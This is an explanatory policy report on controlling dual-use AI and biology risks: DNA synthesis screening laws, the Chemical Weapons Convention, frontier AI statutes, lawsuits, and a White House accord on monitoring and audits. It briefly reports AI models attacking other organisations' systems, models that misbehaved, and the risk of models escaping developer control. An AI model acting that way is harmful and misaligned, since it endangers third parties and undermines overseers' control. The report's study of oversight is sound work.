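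Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory, with audits and real penalties. He calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" and argues that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work. In June 2026 he and other leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter asking for such a law. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

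The DNA companies' support is more telling than the AI developers', because the law would bind the DNA companies. AI developers can request it fairly painlessly. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden falls mainly on companies that make DNA. The DNA companies also have commercial reasons to support a law, since it would impose their costs on cheaper rivals, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large firms can absorb those costs more easily than small ones. But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public, and these companies would gain largely because their rivals could no longer profit from carelessness.

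Some experts consider compulsory screening mostly for show, according to Epstein and colleagues, because publicly funded laboratories already work under their institutions' safety rules. That argument is weakest for buyers outside such institutions, whom suppliers most need to check.

### What the US policy of November 2026 requires

The US government was slow to turn its advice into a requirement. A framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that stated they screened, starting in April 2025. The Trump administration cancelled it that May and ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied. The consortium's protocol stayed in place throughout. External controls can disappear after an election, and an industry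 with its own working standard can cope better when they do.

The new policy, NSTM-6, appeared on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA and RNA or benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

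To be certified, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It must also confirm who its customers are and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers would mostly have attested to their own compliance.

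Reporting no longer depends only on the supplier. The screening tools' operators will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they cannot resolve. A benchtop machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has approved it, with limited exceptions for machines working offline. This matters because a laboratory with its own machine no longer sends its orders to a company.

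The penalties are financial. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Universities therefore have strong reasons to monitor what their staff buy.

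The policy encourages screening of all orders but cannot enforce it for companies, laboratories and individuals without federal funding. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers and may find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to use federal funds.

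A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST will do its part only if it has the money. Monrad and colleagues, whose main project as a funder is screening, welcomed NSTM-6 as a big step but warned that many current screening methods may need repairs because of recent technical advances, including more capable AI agents. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

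### Laws that would cover every buyer

Two bills in Congress would close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, which would include audits and test orders at random intervals. A court could order violators to stop and impose damages of up to $750,000 on a company or $500,000 on an individual.

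The Senate bill also provides for a shared system that would let suppliers compare suspicious orders without exposing customers' confidential data. No supplier could build this alone, because each sees only its own orders. To limit delays, suppliers could offer faster review to universities with a good record, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

The second bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The House has passed a narrower bill on screening standards, H.R. 3029, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin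 Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. Standards alone would not oblige private suppliers to screen.

California has moved faster. BillTrack50's *CA AB70* records that in 2021 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made suppliers join the IGSC or prove that they screened equally well. He signed a new bill, AB 1864, on September 30, 2026.

*AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers anyone who makes synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in California or sells them to customers there, including private ones. Suppliers must follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly state that they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of violation, or about $1.8 million over a year.

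California thus turned the cancelled federal framework into a legal requirement. The law specifies the September 2024 version, so later federal improvements will not apply unless the legislature adopts them. It covers private buyers, whom NSTM-6 does not, but relies on suppliers' own statements, which NSTM-6 largely replaces with testing. Gammack praised California for acting but would prefer one national standard, since a buyer can easily order from another state.

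| Measure | Whose orders it covers | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Members' customers | None in law | In use since 2009 |
| NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding for up to five years | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All US buyers | Damages of up to $750,000 | Not yet law |
| H.R. 10197 | Would reach beyond federally funded buyers | Depends on the final text | In committee when last reported |
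| California's AB 1864 | Buyers in California, and anything made there | Up to $5,000 a day | Signed |
| EU Biotech Act | Buyers in the European Union | Up to 5% of global annual revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Users and suppliers in the United Kingdom | None | Voluntary since October 2024 |

The European proposal, from December 2025, is the strictest and would have member states audit suppliers according to risk. Britain's guidance asks for similar checks but leaves compliance to the companies. Mehta and Hopkins argue that one large market could set the standard for others, because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want their business. They estimate that a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The other half would still pose a risk, because a buyer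 turned away in one country could try another. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk.

### What Responsible Care did to pollution

DNA suppliers have not yet caused a disaster that tested their promises, but the chemical industry began policing itself after one. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the late 1980s the main American trade association for chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and dealing with neighbours. At first no outsider checked whether they followed the codes.

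King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme led members to pollute less. They compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

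One explanation is that membership gave dirty companies some of the reputation of clean ones, and they could keep it with little effort because there was no penalty for falling short. The comparison is weakened, though, by the possibility that companies that chose to join may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

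*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found a quite different result for accidents: membership reduced their likelihood by an estimated 69% or so. The difference makes sense if companies follow the parts of a code that serve their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's plant and injures its workers, while the people who live nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions. AI developers likewise have more to gain from fixing an unreliable model than from preventing a stranger's misuse of it.

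In the mid-2000s the trade association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This answered part of the criticism, since a company could no longer just declare that it followed the codes. But these auditors mainly check that a company has suitable procedures and uses them, not that its emissions fall. Both pollution studies use only data from before the change, so they are evidence against relying on promises that nobody checks, but they don't show whether certification reduced members' pollution.

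### Two pauses by scientists

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research before any law required it. The pause on combining DNA from different organisms began in July 1974, when a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. The committee feared, among other things, that altered bacteria might spread outside the laboratory. The pause ended after the Asilomar conference in California the following February, where about 140 scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. They still ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments.

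The scientists had paused to write rules, and they left a funder to enforce them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on how to contain such work and told institutions to set up committees to oversee it. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. Private companies could choose whether to follow them, and NSTM-6 leaves much the same gap fifty years later. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, closed this gap locally in 1977 by making the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city. Congress considered national laws but passed none, and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

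Asilomar had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on the same funder. The scientists and their staff would also have been among the first infected by an escaped organism. Critics have long complained that the conference concentrated on accidents and said little about deliberate misuse or about who should decide. Experts agree more easily on how strictly a laboratory should contain organisms than on those questions.

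When 39 researchers announced a pause on bird flu research in January 2012, two teams had already made the airborne H5N1 viruses. The US government's biosecurity advisers had asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers. After seeing revised versions, the advisers supported publishing one in full, and a majority supported publishing the other. Both papers appeared that spring and summer. The pause therefore delayed further experiments but did not prevent publication of the original results.

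The researchers ended their own pause in January 2013, saying that they had explained the benefits of the work and that governments had had time to review their rules. They kept the pause in place for laboratories in countries that had not yet settled the conditions for the research, including the United States, which introduced a special funding review for such experiments the next month. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

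The government's halt lasted more than three years, compared with one year for the voluntary pause, and the researchers could not end it themselves. The rules have since become stricter. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, as writing that the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology rests partly on the idea that there are "categories of research too risky to pursue". The scientists of 2012 had never accepted that idea about their own work, which they had agreed to pause and expected to resume.

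### Why AI is a harder case

In each of these fields, self-policing worked best where carelessness would hurt the people being careless. It also helped when someone could withhold money or business. NIH had that power after Asilomar, and federally funded buyers will soon have some of it over DNA suppliers. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who may reward speed, and no single funder can set conditions for all of them.

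An AI developer also gives up more by refusing than a DNA supplier or a scientist does, at least when refusing means holding back a whole model. A DNA supplier that screens orders turns away a small number and keeps selling to everyone else. Scientists who paused gave up some experiments but kept their jobs and their other research. Classifiers that block dangerous requests to a chatbot are more like DNA screening, since they also let most business continue. The record of DNA suppliers therefore gives more reason to expect developers to run such filters than to expect them to stop training or releasing models.

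DNA suppliers also had the advantage of starting with existing official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Even so, they and the government have argued for years over which sequences should cause concern. AI developers have to judge a much wider range of outputs, often without any list. A new molecule like those MegaSyn proposed may resemble a known poison or be dangerous for reasons nobody has recorded.

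The number of people who must cooperate also differs. A few dozen laboratories or suppliers can meet, agree on a protocol and notice who ignores it, but the users of open-weight models are too numerous to do this. Synthesis screening has a similar weakness with suppliers outside the consortium, and benchtop machines are making it worse by letting some customers do their own synthesis.

DNA suppliers can nonetheless compensate for some failures of restraint by AI developers, because someone with a dangerous genetic design still has to obtain the material. But NSTM-6 and the related bills cover only DNA and RNA, so they would not have applied to an order for one of the 40,000 molecules on the MegaSyn list, which a chemist would make by other means. Software exploits need no physical supplier, so an attacker can use one as soon as a model has written it.

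## What do laws and treaties control that restraint cannot, and where do they fail?

Synthesis screening would miss a chemist who tried to make one of the molecules on the MegaSyn list, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would still apply. The convention covers a toxic substance no matter who designed it or how careful the design software's developer was, whereas a developer's restraint binds only that developer.

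How much a law can achieve depends partly on what it acts on.

| What the control acts on | Example | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | California's SB 53 | Companies that train the largest models | State officials, mostly from the companies' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The model | The EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
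| The output | US law on sharing weapons information | Anyone who shares it intending or knowing that it will serve a violent crime | Police and federal prosecutors | Up to 20 years in prison |
| The material | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Member countries and, through their laws, everyone in them | International inspectors and national agencies | Sanctions on countries, prison for individuals |
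| The person who misuses it | US chemical weapons law | Anyone in the United States, and Americans abroad | Police and federal prosecutors | Up to life in prison, or death if somebody dies |

Controls on developers and models can take effect before a dangerous output exists, but current laws cover only general-purpose models. Controls on materials apply to everyone, including people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all, but they are useless against a software exploit. Criminal law also applies to everyone, but it usually takes effect only after someone has begun planning a crime.

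### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member countries, each of which must make the acts it prohibits crimes under national law. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories and investigates suspected attacks.

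The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in schedules, but its ban goes beyond them. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

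A water company can legally hold tonnes of chlorine, which is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. But when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns, OPCW investigators treated the attacks as use of a chemical weapon.

The criterion also covers poisons that are not yet listed. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and members added them to the schedules only in 2019, a year after somebody used one in Salisbury, England. But using them as weapons had been illegal since the treaty began. The same would be true of any new molecule on the MegaSyn list, so designing an unlisted poison with AI does not get around the ban.

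It might escape inspection, however. Countries must declare facilities that handle scheduled chemicals or make other organic chemicals in large amounts, and those declarations largely determine where inspectors routinely go. A small laboratory making a few grams of an unlisted compound would have nothing to declare. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

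### Does a design on a computer count?

The treaty defines chemical weapons as chemicals, munitions and equipment, and a molecular structure in a file is none of these. But members also promise never to develop chemical weapons or help anyone else do so. The treaty does not define "develop". A government that used MegaSyn to choose a new nerve agent would struggle to argue that this was not development, even if its chemists had not started work.

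Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran the program to warn a conference about misuse, a purpose that fits the treaty's exceptions for research and protection. Another company could use an identical file to start a weapons programme. Inspectors often infer intent from the quantity of a chemical, because research does not require a tonne of nerve agent. A list of structures contains no chemical to measure, so they would need other evidence of its owner's intent.

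Courts may also hesitate to apply the ban broadly. American law makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, possess or use a chemical weapon. But in 2014 the US Supreme Court refused to apply that law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly meant to cover ordinary local crimes. A prosecution based only on a file of predicted structures would be even more unusual.

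The law is clearer about sharing such a file. A separate US statute makes it a crime to give someone information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. If Ekins knew that some people who contacted him wanted to design chemical weapons, helping them would probably have been illegal, so his refusals were not purely voluntary.

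The statute requires intent or knowledge, so it covers someone who deliberately helps an attacker but not a scientist who publishes too much with good intentions, such as by printing the whole list as a warning. Only the judgement of the researchers, Spiez Laboratory and the journal kept the details out of print.

### Export controls

Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain software or technical data abroad, or shares it with a foreign national in its own country. US rules cover technical data on listed chemical agents, for example. But published information and software generally fall outside US export rules, so a developer may need a licence to send a program privately to a foreign customer but not to post it publicly online.

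In June 2026 the US government used a 2018 export law on emerging technologies to restrict two commercial AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to take them offline. An export control expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The department feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, and it threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

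Anthropic obeyed the same day, although the order's legal basis was uncertain. Export specialists told reporters that the rules do not control remote access, and customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy. The order also came three days after the release of Fable 5, and a person close to the company said the government had tested and approved it.

MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic's reply to the order. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had reason to worry about fairness, because the administration had already cut government ties with it after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order showed that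 a government can stop a large domestic developer within hours, but not that officials had chosen the right model to stop.

### What the law now requires of frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

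The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that people could find in a substantially similar form without a general-purpose AI model. A developer must explain how it tests for such abilities and what it does when it finds them, then publish a summary of the results when it releases a model. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally.

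SB 53 corrects some weaknesses of voluntary frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This rule would have exposed some of the unexplained rewording that researchers found at xAI and Google DeepMind. The company also may not punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

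New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, and all frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. A new office in that department will be able to write further rules, so New York could change its requirements without passing another law.

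The RAISE Act's maximum fines are small for the companies that its main duties cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut them to a tenth of the original amounts, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest of these companies, with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the European Union, even by companies based elsewhere. Its duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is one-tenth of California's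 threshold.

An official code of practice describes how companies can comply with the AI Act. Signatories must examine four risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and send the Commission a safety report on each new model. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

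| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Duty on chemical and biological weapons | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Test for the risk, publish a framework and follow it | No |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risk | Not in advance, but the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal |

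The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This is the strongest power in the three laws, but a company doesn't need permission to release a model. A recall would come too late for an open-weight model. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* adds that neither the AI Act nor the guidance on it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

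None of the three laws would have applied to the MegaSyn run, because the program was not a general-purpose model and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was far too small for SB 53's main duties. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contain the same concession that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

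### Amodei's proposals for a power to block

Amodei has asked Congress for stronger rules three times in 2026, with different terms each time. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which need government certification before they carry passengers. Under this proposal, outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

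The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was narrower. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House.

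Chemical weapons are missing from both lists of dangers. According to Truthout, the government could not have used the October bill against a model that gave expert help with nerve agents unless the case also involved one of the named dangers. Biological weapons could spread from person to person and kill far more people, which may explain the omission. But California's SB 53 already names chemical weapons, so a federal law on these terms would be narrower on this point.

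In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed a broader government power to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks", which could include chemistry. He also called for risk assessments before training, evaluators working inside every frontier company, and limits on how fast capabilities advance. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new and much more capable model to improve later models.

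Amodei's reason for wanting a law is close to the unilateralist's curse. He wrote that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company to put the public at ...". Companies usually have an interest in avoiding regulation, but Amodei, who heads a company known for restraint, argued that restraint was not enough.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and opposes weakening the right to sue AI companies, according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By contrast, the October bill would have overridden certain state laws. A weak federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

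Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian governments would get ahead. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a political scientist told Stanton that President Trump's administration would veto any regulation they passed.

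### Asking a court to do it

Four advocacy groups have tried to stop frontier development without waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, asking the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The groups' lawsuit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community. They cite incidents in which models attacked other organisations' systems, and company leaders' own warnings that AI could destroy civilisation. In the title of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen, one of the groups, also accuses the AI systems of spreading bioweapons.

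The case uses existing laws, and it could force the companies to hand over internal documents that no regulator has seen. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous the models are, with no advice from a specialist agency and no statute that sets an acceptable level of risk. The leaders' warnings concern future systems, and the past incidents did not involve chemical or biological weapons. Even a complete victory would leave every other developer free to continue.

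Florida sued OpenAI in June and made a more limited request in September, asking the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI said after the September filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since several of OpenAI's models had recently misbehaved. But the threat of a court order gives a company another reason to be careful, and a judge can make it continue a pause that it could otherwise end at any time.

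### What regulators learn, and from whom

The laws on frontier AI depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Under SB 53, a company generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or other serious harm. If a model gave someone expert help with a poison and police caught the person before anyone was hurt, the company would usually have no duty to report it, even though aviation regulators learn a great deal from comparable near misses.

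European rules have a similar gap. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the reporting duty depends on an unclear definition of a serious incident. If a developer doesn't report an incident, the regulator cannot decide whether it was serious. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the European Commission about a breach of an Australian government health site the following month. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

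Companies can also meet a legal duty without changing much. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. He thinks a determined company could probably game any required risk report. Auditors with access to a company's records could compare what it reports with what it does, but neither SB 53 nor the code of practice gives the public a way to do the same.

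### Slow rules, hasty rules and captured regulators

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. American policy has moved faster but less steadily. President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's reporting requirements for large training runs, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before signing SB 53, a less strict bill.

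Amodei argues that detailed AI laws in 2023 and 2024 might have produced paperwork and missed the main risks, because nobody knew how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them. That uncertainty was a good reason to start with transparency, but it is a weaker reason to delay detailed laws now that companies test for weapons-related abilities before most major releases.

Even well-designed controls can hinder useful science. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 30 days' notice before anyone moves its most tightly controlled chemicals between countries, including saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to check whether seafood is safe. In 1999, two years after the treaty came into force, members exempted medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams. The June order against Anthropic was much blunter, since it took two models away from every customer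 because of a concern about foreign users.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's plan would hand power to evaluators with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic while holding back its competitors. The October bill lends some support to the concern about financial ties, because AI companies could have paid the evaluators' salaries under it. Aviation, which Amodei himself uses as a comparison, shows a similar risk. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people.

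The risk of capture is a reason to pay evaluators from public funds or a general levy, and to stop companies from choosing their own. It is a poor reason to prefer self-restraint, because then the company chooses and pays the evaluators and can ignore their advice. Anthropic would probably gain from rules requiring what it already does, as large DNA suppliers would from compulsory screening, but such rules might also make its competitors' customers safer.

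### Koonin's case against regulating development

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist and former US energy official Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but cannot control how capable it becomes worldwide.

Koonin argues that limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. An AI model is a file that people can copy in seconds, and from the outside a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Koonin also expects countries to break agreements that weaken them militarily or economically, as some have broken the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He doubts that voters would support limits for long, because the same technology helps doctors, farmers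 and programmers.

Just Security had offered a partial answer to the verification problem a few months earlier. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make and a small number of cloud providers rent out. Governments could license the largest training runs and require a risk assessment before a developer gets access to that much computing power. Koonin replies in effect that chips are commercially available and that anyone with a credit card can rent them. This is true for modest models, but renting enough chips to train a frontier model costs so much that the cloud provider would notice.

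Controls on computing power would not restrict MegaSyn, which ran overnight at a small company. Many of the biological models with no safeguards are also small enough for a university to train. Koonin's point about verification holds for these tools, and controls on materials become more important.

He also argues that an AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model, whereas a bank depends on its government for a licence and deposit insurance. The events of June suggest the largest companies are less mobile than he thinks. Anthropic disagreed with the order and doubted its basis, but still switched off its best models within a day. A frontier developer needs chips, investors, staff and customers, and the United States has great influence over all of them. Publishing a model's weights would be easier than moving, but it would give away the product the company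 sells.

Domestic laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. California cannot easily fine a Chinese company with no office or customers there, and the United States cannot delete copies of an open-weight model by passing a law. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centres and better protection against the theft or copying of American models. These measures could lengthen the American lead, but Chinese developers have already released open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

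Koonin concludes that rules that slow only Western developers are "strategic abdication". This argument has some force against long pauses, but much less against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require companies to publish, report and keep to their own plans. It is at least as strong against self-restraint, because a foreign company beyond the reach of California's law can ignore Anthropic's example even more easily, and an American company that holds back alone loses more of its lead than one whose domestic competitors must hold back too.

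On dual-use outputs, Koonin is closer to supporters of regulation than his general argument suggests. He would require frontier companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. He also favours narrow international bans on using AI to design chemical or biological weapons, because such bans would sacrifice few benefits. As precedents, he cites DNA screening and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing".

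A ban of that kind would face his own verification problem, since an inspector can visit a chemical plant or send a test order to a DNA supplier but cannot see what someone runs on a private computer. It would still make deliberate design work a crime before anyone made a substance, and settle the question that the word "develop" leaves open in the chemical weapons treaty. Governments would have to word it carefully. A ban on all such design would have criminalized the MegaSyn run, whose scientists raised the alarm, but with an exception for research, others could pass off weapons design as research.

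## Can outside audits and signed accords make restraint dependable without a law?

The laws in California and New York do not let officials block an AI model, and Congress has not passed a law that would. The federal government has asked developers to let outsiders check their work. The companies still decide whether to hold a model back, but an outside check could make it harder for them to break a promise quietly. How much harder depends on what the outsiders can see, who pays them, and what happens when they find a problem.

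### What six companies signed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

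The accord describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor then assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which says the monitoring should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The accord is broader on this point than the draft bill Anthropic circulated the following month, which left out chemical weapons.

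The accord is much less detailed about the auditors. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no qualifications, test of independence or method for them, and does not require anyone to publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. The accord also doesn't specify what the directors must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

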